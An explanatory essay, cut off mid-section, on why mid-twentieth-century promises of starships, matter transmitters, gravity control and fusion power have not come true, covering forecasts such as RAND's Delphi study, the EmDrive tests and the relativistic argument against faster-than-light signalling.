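# Why faster-than-light travel, force fields, teleportation and other promised technologies have not appeared, and which of them physics rules out

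## What was promised in the middle of the twentieth century, and by whom?

Between about 1945 and 1970, novelists, television producers, magazine editors and research institutes described a future of starships, matter transmitters, gravity control, towns on the Moon, personal aircraft and cheap electricity from nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei that powers the Sun. Most of it has not arrived, for differing reasons. A technology is *contradicted by known physics* if it would require a law that has passed every test in the relevant conditions to be false. It *needs undiscovered physics* if present theory does not strictly exclude it, but it requires a kind of matter or effect that nobody has found in the needed form or amount. It is *allowed but impractical* if it breaks no physical law, but has so far failed because of energy, cost, safety, noise, regulation or lack of demand.

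The promises came from both forecasters and fiction writers. A forecaster names an event and usually a date, and can turn out to be wrong, while a fiction writer only needs a device that keeps the plot moving. A science-fiction writer argues in Scientific American's *Science Fiction* that the genre exists to entertain, and that when one of its inventions comes true, it is nearly always by accident. Years before social media, the same writer had published a story about the deliberate spread of false news, and had meant it as a joke. People who studied the subject professionally gave a date for the fusion plant but not for the starship, though those who ask today what became of the two tend to list them together.

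### Devices in stories

The warp drive and the transporter owe most of their fame to *Star Trek*, the American television series that began in 1966. A warp drive, as physicists now use the term, is a hypothetical moving region of curved spacetime that would carry a ship with it. The scriptwriters' manual, quoted in the Harvard Gazette (2013), gives a simpler account, in which engines annihilate matter with antimatter to release enough power to "warp space and exceed the speed of light". Warp factor one is the speed of light, 186,000 miles (about 300,000 kilometres) per second. The crew needed such an engine to reach a new planet every week, since even light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun.

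The *Star Trek* transporter takes a person apart on the ship and reassembles them on a planet. According to a well-known story, it was invented because the producers could not afford to film landings. Smithsonian Magazine (2023) calls this a legend, but it holds up fairly well. Gene Roddenberry, who created the series, gave the same explanation in a 1968 book about its making, which SlashFilm's *Star Trek Transporters Served A Practical Purpose On The Sci-Fi Set* quotes. An episode then cost about $185,000, and Roddenberry said that landing a fourteen-storey ship every week would have used up the whole budget. He added that the shortage of money had improved the scripts, because beaming the crew down put viewers "well into the story by script page two".

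Documents from 1964 fit that account. Roddenberry gave a first proposal to the network NBC on 11 March, according to Gizmodo's *Read the first draft of Gene Roddenberry's Star Trek pitch*. In it the ship mostly stayed in orbit, and Den of Geek's *Star Trek* notes that "recon vehicles" came before the transporter. By 29 June the landing party was stepping into a "transporter chamber", according to a dated quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Gene Roddenberry*. The change came within about four months, while Roddenberry was still working out what the series would look like. The remark about pacing may owe something to hindsight, but the problem of the weekly landing was there from the start. The budget cannot explain the idea of matter transmission itself, which had appeared in fiction by 1877, in a story by Edward Page Mitchell that Smithsonian Magazine mentions.

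In fiction, force fields are immaterial barriers that stop solid objects, beams or air. They served a similar purpose, because a ship with a force field could survive an attack and return in the following week's episode.

### The RAND study of 1964

Forecasts with specific dates came from other sources. *Popular Mechanics* had printed them since 1903, in a tone that Wang's *Technological predictions* describes as confident and matter-of-fact. In the 1960s forecasting also became a professional activity. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred likely innovations, and G. Harry Stine extrapolated a curve of rising top speeds.

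The most systematic forecast came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that advised the US military. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, asked experts what the next fifty years would bring in six fields: scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of those 82 were RAND staff or consultants.

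Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi technique, which collects expert opinion without a meeting. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. Because the members never argued face to face, nobody had to defend a position taken in public or give way to a famous colleague. The science panel first proposed inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and Gordon and Helmer reduced these to 49 items. For each item, every expert then divided 100 percentage points of probability among a series of periods, running from the next few years to "later" and "never". Gordon and Helmer used these figures to calculate the year by which each expert thought the item was as likely as not to have appeared, and took the median of those years as the panel's date. The median for reliable weather forecasts was 1975, with a quarter of the experts' years falling before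 1972 and a quarter after 1988.

In the last two rounds, the experts saw the majority's view, those who disagreed gave their reasons, and everyone could revise their answers. On repeated questions, the gap between the lower and upper quartiles typically shrank to about five eighths of its original width. This closer agreement did not necessarily make the forecasts more accurate. The panels were also small, averaging 14.5 completed questionnaires per round, and the authors conceded that many respondents were answering outside their speciality.

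The science panel's median forecast for controlled fusion power was 1986, with quartiles at 1980 and 2000. Its median for limited weather control, which meant a substantial effect on regional weather at an acceptable cost, was 1990, with quartiles at 1987 and 2000. The automation panel expected that by 1990 a machine would be able to understand standard IQ tests and score above 150.

The space panel considered a Moon base where ten people would stay indefinitely. Gordon and Helmer included such a base in their composite picture of the world in 1984, together with crewed flights past Mars and Venus, and forecast that people would land on Mars by 2000. The space experts agreed closely about the near future, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable the experts expected the space programme to keep. Others at RAND also took the idea of a Moon base seriously. In *A Program of Astronomy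 Research on the Moon and Its Logistics Implications*, Freeman, Moore and Schilling examined how to supply a lunar observatory and tentatively judged it feasible in the 1970s and 1980s.

The science panel also forecast a date for two-way communication with extraterrestrials. Its chart lists developments by median date, and contact falls between breeding intelligent animals for simple labour (2020) and controlling gravity (2063). In their sketch of the year 2100, Gordon and Helmer called such contact "a definite possibility".

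Gravity control is the oddest entry. It meant changing the gravitational field itself, and no experiment then or since has shown a way to do that. In the third questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer told the science panel that most members thought it would probably never happen, and in any case not within fifty years. Yet the final median was 2063, with a lower quartile of 2030 and an upper quartile of "never", so at least a quarter of the panel still thought it would not happen at all. Gordon and Helmer listed this among the results that surprised them, because they had expected the panel to reject gravity control outright. They also warned that precise dates so far ahead mean little. The 2063 figure is best read as the middle of a deep disagreement among a dozen or so people, rather than as an estimate of when laboratories would succeed.

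In the report, Gordon and Helmer also suggested using gravity control to lift enemy troops off the ground. The idea appears in a column of military uses that they added to the panels' forecasts, but RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), credits it to a panelist.

A median of "never" meant that at least half of the panel did not expect the event at any date. The space panel gave that answer for a military force on the Moon and a strategic fleet in orbit around the Sun. Its chart places three other projects between those two, and so also at "never": clearing the belts of radiation trapped around the Earth, driving spacecraft with a series of nuclear explosions, and pushing them with a laser based on the Moon. The science panel's chart ends with the use of telepathy in communications, below an item with a median of 2600. The experts thus answered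 "never" for several projects that break no law of physics, but gave a date for gravity control, which would need an effect that nobody had ever observed.

### Heinlein, Clarke and Asimov

Three of the best-known science-fiction authors of the time also published forecasts under their own names, and these were more cautious than their novels. In 1949 Robert Heinlein drew up a list of predictions for the year 2000, which the magazine *Galaxy* published in February 1952 as "Where To?" (Black Gate, *Robert A. Heinlein Predicts the Future… of 2000!*). Open Culture's *Sci-Fi Writer Robert Heinlein Imagines the Year 2000 in 1949* (2013) gives the full list. Heinlein expected that by the end of the century people would have explored the solar system and would be building the first ship meant for the nearest star. He also expected that travel at a thousand miles an hour, for a cent a mile, would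 be commonplace and that a personal telephone would fit in a handbag. Black Gate's summary adds personal flying vehicles.

Heinlein said only that controlling gravity would be "a major objective of applied physics". His second list, of things "we won't get soon, if ever", included time travel, travel faster than light, the "radio" transmission of matter, and manlike robots with manlike reactions. Heinlein, a leading science fiction author, published this list twelve years before Roddenberry wrote the transporter into *Star Trek*.

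Arthur C. Clarke, the British author who had proposed the communications satellite in 1945, included a decade-by-decade chart of expected advances up to 2100 in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. According to The Engineer's *We are on a road to somewhere*, which dates the chart to 1958, it predicted fusion power by 1990, the colonisation of other planets by 2000 and gravity control by 2050. A partial copy that tinerj posted on a pilots' forum lists translating machines for 1970, landings on the planets for 1980, interstellar probes for 2020 and control of the climate for 2070. The two versions differ on the date of a global library (2005 or 2010), but both give 1990 for fusion.

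Clarke did not want readers to rely on the dates. According to the introduction to the 1999 edition, his only concern was "with what, not with when" (Arsov, 2025, *Quotes*, reproduces long extracts from this edition). On fusion, Clarke reported that some scientists expected it in ten years and others in fifty. There was some reason for confidence about space, because the first Moon landing came nine years before the 1978 date Clarke had given it in a novel written in 1947, when most people thought that date wildly optimistic.

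Clarke also accepted the light limit, the rule that no matter, energy or message overtakes a light signal travelling through the same region of space. The starships in the book come very close to the speed of light but never reach it. The publisher's advertising copy for Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* was less restrained, and promised readers "how we will actually live in the year 2100", including gravity control. Much of what people now remember as broken promises began in the same way, as an author's inquiry into what might be possible that was presented to the public as an announcement.

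Isaac Asimov, a biochemist and novelist, wrote an essay for the *New York Times* in August 1964 about an imaginary visit to a world's fair in 2014. He expected that by then there would be an experimental fusion plant or two, robots that were "neither common nor very good", and only uncrewed landings on Mars, with a crewed expedition in preparation. Open Culture found many of his forecasts surprisingly accurate.

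### The promises and the present

The table compares thirteen of the promised technologies with what exists in late 2026. The middle column is marked to show where nobody named above gave a date.

| Technology | Date given, and by whom | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic translation | 1970, Clarke | In everyday use |
| Permanent Moon base | By 1984, Gordon and Helmer | None; the last visitors left in 1972 |
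| Fusion power | 1986, Gordon and Helmer; 1990, Clarke | Experiments; no plant sells electricity |
| Regional weather control | 1990, Gordon and Helmer | Cloud seeding, with small local effects |
| People on Mars | By 2000, Gordon and Helmer | Robots only |
| Travel at 1,000 miles an hour for a cent a mile | By 2000, Heinlein | No supersonic airliner in service since 2003 |
| Personal flying vehicles | By 2000, Heinlein | Prototypes and a few small aircraft |
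| Telephone that fits in a handbag | By 2000, Heinlein | Billions in use |
| Interstellar probe | 2020, Clarke | None built to reach another star |
| Gravity control | 2050, Clarke; 2063, Gordon and Helmer | No known way to do it |
| Faster-than-light ship | No date; "not soon, if ever", in effect, from Heinlein | None |
| Matter transmitter | No date; the same verdict from Heinlein | None; laboratories can transfer the quantum state of a particle, but not the particle |
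| Force field | No date; a device of fiction | None that stops solid objects in general |

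## When can physics say that something is impossible?

The three categories (contradicted by known physics, needing undiscovered physics, and allowed but impractical) are useful only if physicists can tell a device that a law forbids from one that is merely hard to build. In *From Wormholes to the Warp Drive*, Hiscock argues that physicists should set limits on future engineers only where a project violates well-tested and accepted laws. The scale of a project is not enough to rule it out. Hiscock's example is a ship that constantly accelerates at one g, the acceleration of a falling object on Earth. Its crew could travel to the centre of the Galaxy and back in a little over 40 years of their own time, while 60,000 years passed at home. Even with perfect conversion of mass into energy, the fuel would outweigh a planet, but no known law prevents the trip.

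Some devices fit neither extreme. Charles Adler, a physicist who writes about science fiction, sorts failed inventions by whether physical law, cost, safety or social norms stop them. Wright (2021), in *When Sci-Fi Predicts the Future—and When it Doesn’t*, reports that Adler thinks physical law stops the warp drive and cost stops the space elevator, a cable into orbit. Hiscock gives a more exact account of the warp drive, in which Einstein's theory of gravity has a solution that describes one, but it requires a large concentration of negative mass. Laboratories have seen only a minute quantum effect of that kind, and nobody has found more or proved that more cannot exist. This objection is weaker than a broken physical law but much stronger than a high price, so the warp drive needs a separate category.

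### Conservation laws and perpetual motion

Under a conservation law, the total amount of some quantity never changes in a system that nothing outside disturbs. Momentum, which is mass multiplied by velocity, is conserved. If a person standing on smooth ice throws a heavy stone backwards, they slide forwards, and the two momenta cancel. A rocket moves forwards in the same way by pushing exhaust out behind it. Energy is also conserved, even as it changes between motion, heat, light and chemical energy.

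In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether showed that, in any theory of the usual mathematical form, total momentum is constant if the laws of physics are the same everywhere, and total energy is constant if they are the same at all times. Total energy is harder to define for the whole expanding universe, but this doesn't affect a machine in a laboratory. If such a machine violated conservation of momentum or energy, the basic laws of physics would have to vary from place to place or over time.

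A perpetual motion machine of the first kind would deliver more energy than it takes in, violating conservation of energy. One of the second kind would turn heat from its surroundings entirely into work, like a ship that drove itself by cooling the sea. This would conserve energy but violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which no process can turn heat entirely into work without causing some other change. Endless motion alone violates neither law. *Zero-point fluctuations in rotation* (2013) proposes an object that would rotate forever in its lowest-energy state, which is consistent with both laws because nobody could extract any work from it.

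Rearranging the parts of a machine cannot make it create energy, because if every wheel, magnet and pipe obeys the conservation of energy, so does the whole machine. By contrast, a lighter engine may be enough to fix an aircraft that is too heavy to fly.

Physicists have questioned even these laws when evidence seemed to contradict them. In the 1920s they found that the electrons from certain radioactive decays carried away less energy than the atoms had lost, and Niels Bohr considered whether energy might be conserved only on average. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle carried away the rest. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956.

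### Famous mistakes about impossibility

Eminent scientists have often called things impossible shortly before somebody did them. In 1901 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* that small flying machines have an advantage over large ones, because doubling every dimension multiplies the weight by eight but the wing area only by four. He expected the first successful flyer to be made by a watchmaker and to carry nothing heavier than an insect. A machine that could carry a person, he thought, would need "some new metal or some new force".

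The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out speed. A wing's lift grows with the square of its speed, so the doubled machine only has to fly about 1.4 times as fast. That takes an engine with more power for its weight, and petrol engines were improving quickly. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) quotes a further objection, which Newcomb published on 22 October 1903. He asked how a pilot could ever stop an aeroplane that needs speed to stay up. The Wright brothers flew eight weeks later, and pilots stop by touching the ground before the wing loses its lift. Newcomb had also conceded that a mechanical bird no heavier than a real one, with the same wing movements, would fly, which implies that no physical law ruled out mechanical flight.

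A. W. Bickerton's 1926 argument looks more like a genuine appeal to physics. Clarke quotes it in a chapter of *Profiles of the Future*, abridged in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017). A projectile needs a speed of about 7 miles (11.27 kilometres) a second to escape the Earth. At that speed each gram has 15,180 calories of kinetic energy, but a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500. Bickerton concluded that the explosive had only a tenth of the energy it needed to escape, even without a payload.

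Both figures are about right. Clarke pointed out that the mistake was to assume that the fuel has to escape too. Ten kilograms of nitroglycerine contain enough energy to send one kilogram away from the Earth, as long as the nitroglycerine stays behind. A rocket needs somewhat more, because its exhaust also carries off energy. If all the energy of nitroglycerine went into the motion of the exhaust, the gas would leave at about 3.54 kilometres a second. The rocket equation gives the ratio of starting mass to final mass as e raised to the power of the final speed divided by the exhaust speed, which here is e to the power 3.18, or about 24. So burning 23 kilograms of explosive could launch one kilogram of payload, ignoring tanks, engines, air resistance and the time spent climbing against gravity.

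Real rockets use fuels such as kerosene with liquid oxygen, which holds more energy per kilogram than nitroglycerine, as the pioneers Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Robert Goddard had explained years before Bickerton wrote. In 1959 a Soviet rocket burned several hundred tons of it, mostly close to the Earth, and delivered half a ton to the Moon. An editor's note in Fabius Maximus points out that Bickerton was discussing a giant gun. The energy argument fails for a gun too, since the charge does not have to follow the shell to the Moon. Even so, in 1935 *Random Notes*, a New Zealand newspaper column, still presented the figure of 15,000 calories as a nearly insurmountable obstacle.

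The astronomer J. W. Campbell made a subtler mistake in 1941, calculating that a return trip to the Moon would take a million tons at launch for every pound of payload. Clarke put the figure for the rockets of about 1960 at roughly one ton. The mathematics was sound, but Campbell had assumed a wasteful route and an acceleration so gentle that the rocket would burn most of its fuel at low altitude, working against gravity.

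Richard Woolley's argument against space travel gave readers less to check. Reviewing a book on rockets for *Nature* in 1936, he called space travel "essentially impracticable" because of fundamental difficulties. Twenty years later, newly arrived in Britain as Astronomer Royal, he called it "utter bilge", and Sputnik went into orbit the following year. Newton's laws of motion already allowed artificial satellites, and "impracticable" is a judgment about engineering and money.

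Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, was wrong for a different reason. He often mocked the idea of power from atoms, and died in 1937, five years before the first nuclear chain reaction. According to another chapter of Clarke's book, in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke*, Rutherford had missed the possibility that somebody might discover a nuclear reaction that released more energy than it took to start. In the experiments of the time, most of the particles fired at a target missed the nuclei, so the apparatus used far more energy than it released. Rutherford was right that no reaction known in 1933 could provide power, but he had no grounds for ruling out an undiscovered one. By 1939, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered uranium fission, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had explained it. Fission can release more energy than it takes to start because each splitting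 nucleus emits neutrons that can split others.

In Clarke's hardest case, which is imaginary, a physicist in 1890 hears that pushing together two pieces of a certain metal will release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal. The physicist replies that energy cannot come from nowhere, and that no spring, battery or chemical could supply so much. The atomic bomb later showed that the list of known energy sources was incomplete, but it did not violate the conservation of energy. A sound claim of impossibility has to follow from a physical law alone, without relying on a list that a later discovery might extend.

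### Clarke's laws

Clarke concluded from these mistakes that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, but one who calls it impossible is "very probably wrong". In physics, Clarke added, "elderly" means over thirty. This rule became the first of Clarke's three laws. The University of Warwick's *Clarke's Third Law* traces the full set to the 1973 revision of the book. The second law is that the only way to find the limits of the possible is to go a little way past them. The third and most famous is that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic.

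Clarke's first law fits Newcomb, Bickerton and Woolley well, but he chose them because they were wrong. Scientists who reject perpetual motion machines have been right every time, but nobody collects those cases. Clarke seems to have accepted that such cases are different, since he contrasted the electric light bulb, which experts had ridiculed, with a "wild-and-woolly dream like perpetual motion". The law is therefore a warning about engineering judgements and gives no reason to doubt a rejection based on a conservation law. The half of the law about what is possible is also limited, because it doesn't predict when something will be achieved. Physicists have correctly called fusion power possible since the 1950s, but no fusion plant yet sells electricity.

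### The EmDrive

The EmDrive is a sealed metal cavity, wider at one end than the other. Its supporters say that it pushes itself along when microwaves bounce around inside, and the British engineer Roger Shawyer was promoting it by 2002. Nothing comes out of the cavity, and the microwaves' pushes on its two ends and sloping sides add up to zero. Millis (2011), in *Progress in Revolutionary Propulsion Physics*, compares electromagnetic schemes that push only against part of their own vehicle to trying to move a car by pressing on its dashboard from inside.

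Light carries momentum, so a spacecraft can propel itself by letting light escape. A perfect beam produces thrust equal to its power divided by the speed of light, or about 3.3 micronewtons per kilowatt. In 2016 a NASA team reported 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt from an EmDrive, 360 times as much. Aerospace America compares a force of 1.2 millinewtons to a honeybee landing on a flower.

Even that small force would be enough for a perpetual motion machine. An engine that pushes with force F on a vehicle moving at speed v delivers a power of F times v. Suppose that an EmDrive consumes 1,000 watts and pushes with 0.0012 newtons at any speed. It delivers 120 watts at 100 kilometres a second, 1,000 watts at 833 kilometres a second, and more than it consumes above that speed. At twice that speed it delivers 2,000 watts, so a generator beside the vehicle's track could draw off the power, return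 half to the drive and have 1,000 watts left over.

Higgins (2015), in *Reconciling a Reactionless Propulsive Drive with the First Law of Thermodynamics*, counts the total energy used from a standing start. This doubles the break-even speed, to about 1,670 kilometres a second here, because the vehicle must first make up for the energy it used while moving slowly. Earlier reports had suggested thrusts of 0.4 newtons per kilowatt, for which Higgins obtains a break-even speed of only 5 kilometres a second. At that thrust, a 100-kilogram vehicle supplied with a gigawatt would take in 2.23 billion joules along a 10-kilometre track and reach the end with 4 billion joules of kinetic energy. For a beam of light, output matches input only at the speed of light, which no vehicle with mass can reach. Higgins concludes that any drive without propellant could, in principle, produce free energy if it gave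 more thrust per kilowatt than a beam of light.

A drive whose thrust faded as the vehicle sped up, as a supporter might propose, would also contradict the principle of relativity. Its thrust would have to depend on an absolute speed, but speed has meaning only relative to something else, and there is nothing outside a sealed box in empty space to measure its speed against.

White, March and colleagues describe the NASA test in *Measurement of Impulsive Thrust from a Closed Radio Frequency Cavity in Vacuum*. In a vacuum chamber, they mounted a copper cavity 23 centimetres long on a torsion pendulum, a horizontal arm that turns slightly under a tiny sideways force. They made six runs at each of three power levels, half of them with the cavity reversed. The reported forces ranged from 30 to 128 micronewtons. They averaged about 39 micronewtons at 40 watts, 86 at 60 watts and 88 at 80 watts,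 so raising the power from 60 to 80 watts produced almost no extra thrust.

Heat was the main difficulty. The amplifier's metal heat sink expanded as it warmed, which shifted the pendulum's balance in the same direction as the supposed thrust, whichever way the cavity faced. In vacuum, this drift was slightly larger than the supposed thrust. White and colleagues attributed the sudden part of the movement to thrust and the gradual part to heat, but conceded that they would need a different kind of measuring balance to rule heat out definitively.

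In *Uncertain Propulsion Breakthroughs?* (2016), Millis, Hathaway and colleagues found this method subjective. When the NASA team pointed the cavity along the arm, so that thrust could not turn the arm, the total deflection was about as large as before. The team had not run the same power through a dummy load, which would have shown how much of the movement came from heat and cables. A follow-up in Centauri Dreams (2017) added that currents in the liquid-metal electrical contacts could have produced sideways forces. Millis and colleagues still did not rule out a new effect from the data alone, and they called for better experiments.

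One of those colleagues, Martin Tajmar of the Dresden University of Technology, carried them out. National Geographic (2018) reported that Tajmar's group had traced an apparent thrust to an electromagnetic interaction outside the drive, and had been unable to shield the apparatus fully from the Earth's magnetic field. For the next version, the group powered the drive from batteries to avoid forces from cables, and hung it from a bearing, which removed most of the thermal drift. *High-Accuracy Thrust Measurements of the EMDrive and Elimination of False-Positive Effects* (2021) reports no thrust over a wide band of frequencies, with an upper limit below the thrust of a light beam of the same power. Sutter (2021) reports in *In a comprehensive new test, the EmDrive fails to generate any thrust* that the group could reproduce NASA's apparent thrust with one kind of mounting, which warped as the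 drive warmed up, and could eliminate it with another. Tajmar told reporters that the measurements refuted the claims by three orders of magnitude, while the published abstract gives at least two, which is consistent with the factor of 360 between NASA's value and the light-beam limit.

White and colleagues had suggested that the EmDrive might push against the quantum vacuum, the fluctuating fields of empty space, without violating the conservation laws. An unknown source of energy or momentum is not an absurd idea, since in 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium continuously gives off heat with no visible supply of energy. Other researchers' measurements confirmed radium's heat, but the EmDrive's thrust disappeared when others tested it.

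### Kaku, Carroll and Deutsch

The physicist Michio Kaku proposed a similar classification in *Physics of the Impossible* (2008). Kaku's Class I covers technologies that are impossible today but violate no known law, and that might arrive in some form within a century or two. Class II technologies are at the edge of present understanding and might take thousands or millions of years. Class III technologies violate known laws, and Kaku found only two to discuss, perpetual motion machines and precognition. The weakness of the scheme is its timetable, because physics cannot predict when a technology will arrive. Class I also groups force fields with starships, although the main obstacle to a starship is the energy it needs, while no known force is suitable for a force field of the fictional kind.

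Another physicist, Sean Carroll, argues for a firmer boundary in *The Big Picture* (2016) and elsewhere, on the grounds that the laws governing everyday matter are completely known. People, tables and planets consist of a few kinds of particle, acting on one another through a few forces. Quantum field theory links the ways particles can interact, so a new particle that noticeably affected ordinary atoms should also appear when accelerators smash ordinary particles together. Searches have found none. Experiments with sensitive balances have also ruled out new long-range forces strong enough to be useful. Whatever remains undiscovered must therefore be too heavy or too short-lived, or interact too weakly, to noticeably affect everyday objects or machines built from atoms.

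Physicists felt equally secure before the discovery of X-rays and radioactivity. Carroll responds that nineteenth-century physics had no comparable way of working out where unknown effects might exist, and that its laws still hold in the conditions where people had tested them. His argument is persuasive against telepathy or a self-propelled microwave cavity. It is weaker against warp drives, because he does not claim that it covers strong gravity. Knowing the laws also doesn't reveal all the ways matter can behave under them. Physicists already knew the laws of electrons and atoms in 1986, when a family of ceramics turned out to conduct electricity without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures.

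In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, claims that anything the laws of nature don't forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. He reasons that if people could never bring about some physical change, whatever they knew, that permanent failure would itself be a regularity of nature, which some law would explain. Clarke had reached a similar position in 1962, with the condition that people must want the thing "greatly enough".

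The argument is useful against dismissals like Woolley's, but it covers resources only briefly. Even if no law of nature forbids a technology, it may never be built because the necessary energy is out of reach or because everyone with the money prefers to spend it elsewhere. Deutsch's "achievable" also has no deadline, so it is a poor guide to what will exist in 2060. Where physics is incomplete, as with negative mass, nobody can yet tell whether the laws of nature allow a device.

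### Existence proofs

An existence proof, a natural or built example, can show that something is possible without any general theory. One secure example shows both that no law forbids it and that no necessary ingredient is missing. Birds showed that objects heavier than air could fly, the Sun shows that fusion releases energy, and the brain shows that matter can think.

An existing example proves only that something is possible at the scale and under the conditions of that example. Newcomb remarked that the condor, which weighs much less than a person, was said to fly with difficulty after a heavy meal, so bird flight didn't prove that a machine could carry a pilot. The Sun doesn't prove that fusion can work in a power station, because it holds its fuel together with the gravity of 330,000 Earth masses, which no power station can copy. The example must also be real. White and colleagues described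 their NASA tests of the EmDrive as "more an exercise in existence proof" than an attempt at high performance, but the Dresden measurements found no thrust.

A natural example shows that something is possible, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it is impossible. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first artificial nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, they knew of no natural one. Thirty years later, French scientists found the remains of several at Oklo in Gabon, where uranium ore had sustained chain reactions about two billion years ago. Nobody has seen anything travel faster than light or cancel gravity either, but in those cases theory gives further reasons for doubt.

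## Can anything be sent faster than light?

The theoretical case against faster-than-light travel rests on special relativity, which Albert Einstein published in 1905. Einstein assumed that the laws of physics are the same for everyone who moves at a steady velocity, and that everyone measures the same speed for light in empty space, 299,792 kilometres a second, however fast they or the light source are moving. Both assumptions can hold only if people in relative motion disagree about times and distances. A clock that passes at speed v runs slow by the Lorentz factor, 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. At an airliner's speed this factor differs from 1 by less than a trillionth. At 0.8 of light speed it is 5/3, so a ship's clock advances six years while ten pass on Earth.

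The limit is the speed of light in empty space. Water slows light to about three quarters of that speed, and fast electrons in a nuclear reactor's cooling pool travel faster than light does there, which produces a blue glow.

### The energy needed to approach light speed

The Lorentz factor also determines energy. A body of mass m has a kinetic energy of mc² multiplied by the factor minus one. For one kilogram, this gives:

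| Speed | Lorentz factor | Kinetic energy | Equivalent in TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 c | 2.29 | 1.16 × 10¹⁷ joules | 28 megatons |
| 0.99 c | 7.09 | 5.47 × 10¹⁷ joules | 131 megatons |
| 0.9999 c | 70.7 | 6.27 × 10¹⁸ joules | 1,500 megatons |

Under Newton's formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², a kilogram would need 4.5 × 10¹⁶ joules to reach the speed of light. In relativity, the energy needed grows without limit as v approaches the speed of light, c. Near c, making the gap between v and c a hundred times smaller takes about ten times as much energy. Particle accelerators confirm this limit. Protons in the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva have carried enough energy to travel at 120 times the speed of light by Newton's formula, but they move about 3 metres a second slower than light.

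Launching one craft from another does not get it past the speed of light, because speeds u and v combine to give (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²). If a ship moving away from Earth at 0.8c fires a probe forwards at 0.8c, the probe moves away from Earth at 0.976c. *Lectures on Faster-than-Light Travel and Time Travel* (Shoshany, 2019) describes another measure of motion, rapidity, which adds directly and has no maximum. A crew with enough fuel could keep accelerating forever without reaching the speed of light.

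This argument shows that nothing with mass can accelerate to or past the speed of light. It does not exclude a particle that has moved faster than light since its creation, but the argument from cause and effect applies to that case too.

### A message into the past

Suppose a ship leaves Earth at 80% of the speed of light, with its clock and Earth's both at zero, and each has a transmitter whose messages arrive instantly. Earth sends a question in year 10, when the ship is eight light-years away. The ship's clock runs slow relative to Earth's, so it reads year 6 when the question arrives.

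The crew replies at once. From the crew's point of view, the ship is at rest and Earth is receding at 0.8 c, so Earth's clock runs slower than theirs. When six years have passed on the ship, only 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 years have passed on Earth. A reply that is instantaneous from their point of view therefore reaches Earth in year 3.6, more than six years before Earth sends the question.

Both sides are right about the clocks. People in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment. By Earth's reckoning, the ship's year 6 coincides with Earth's year 10, but by the ship's reckoning it coincides with Earth's year 3.6. This disagreement is harmless if messages travel at light speed. A radio question sent from Earth in year 10 would reach the ship in the ship's year 30, and the reply would reach Earth in Earth's year 90.

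The messages do not have to be instantaneous. If each travelled at 4 c as measured by its sender, the question would arrive in the ship's year 7.5 and the reply in Earth's year 5.6. With this ship, any message speed above 2 c would bring the reply back before the question was sent. Slower signals need a faster ship. If they travel 10 per cent faster than light, the ship must exceed about 99.55 per cent of light speed. Any fixed signal speed above that of light would allow a message into the past, given a fast enough ship.

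Richard Tolman published this paradox in 1917, and Einstein had pointed it out ten years earlier, according to *An Introduction to the Theory of Tachyons* (2011). Shoshany turns it into a contradiction using two space stations. The first station transmits at a set time unless it has already received a signal, and the second always answers. Because the answer would arrive before the set time, the first station transmits if and only if it does not transmit.

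### Ways out and what they cost

The example assumes that the ship's transmitter, as measured from the ship, works exactly as Earth's does when measured from Earth. It also assumes that people can choose whether to send a message and what to put in it. Finally, it requires signals in both directions. *A note on a new paradox in superluminal signalling* (Perepelitsa, 2017) argues that one-way signals cannot form a loop. Banning replies would avoid the paradox, but relativity gives no reason why Earth could transmit and the ship could not.

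Another way to avoid a paradox is to assume a preferred frame, a single state of motion that the laws of physics treat differently from all others. *Faster-than-c signals, special relativity, and causality* points out that no paradox can arise if faster-than-light signals always move forwards in time in that frame. Suppose Earth is at rest in it. The question still reaches the ship in its year 6, but the fastest possible reply now arrives in Earth's year 10. As measured by the crew, that reply takes 10.7 years and travels at only 1.25 c.

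A preferred frame would violate Einstein's first principle, the principle of relativity, because a ship's crew could measure their speed through empty space by comparing their fastest signals in different directions. Physicists call the symmetry between frames Lorentz invariance, and some study theories that break it. One is Hořava-Lifshitz gravity, an attempt to combine gravity with quantum theory. *Gravitational wave propagation in Hořava-Lifshitz gravity* (2026) uses observed gravitational waves to limit how far the theory can depart from Einstein's. No experiment has found a preferred frame.

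One could also accept messages into the past but allow only consistent histories, in which something always prevents the reply from stopping the question from being sent. Physicists discuss this idea mainly for time machines made of curved spacetime. For faster-than-light signals, it would mean that a transmitter could fail today because of what somebody will do in ten years, and nobody has observed this.

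Sending a message faster than light through ordinary space would contradict known physics, because either the principle of relativity would have to fail or effects would have to precede their causes. Physicists rely on the rule that causes come first because they know of no exception to it. The rule does not follow from relativity, whose equations work equally well with time reversed.

### Tachyons

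In 1967 Gerald Feinberg, a physicist at Columbia University, published a quantum theory of particles that always travel faster than light, which he named tachyons, from the Greek word for swift. Milburn (2019), in *Ahead of Time*, traces Feinberg's interest to "Beep", a 1954 science-fiction story by James Blish. In the story, a communicator delivers messages instantly, each preceded by a beep that turns out to contain every message anyone has sent or ever will send. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford recalled that Feinberg wanted to find out whether such a device was possible.

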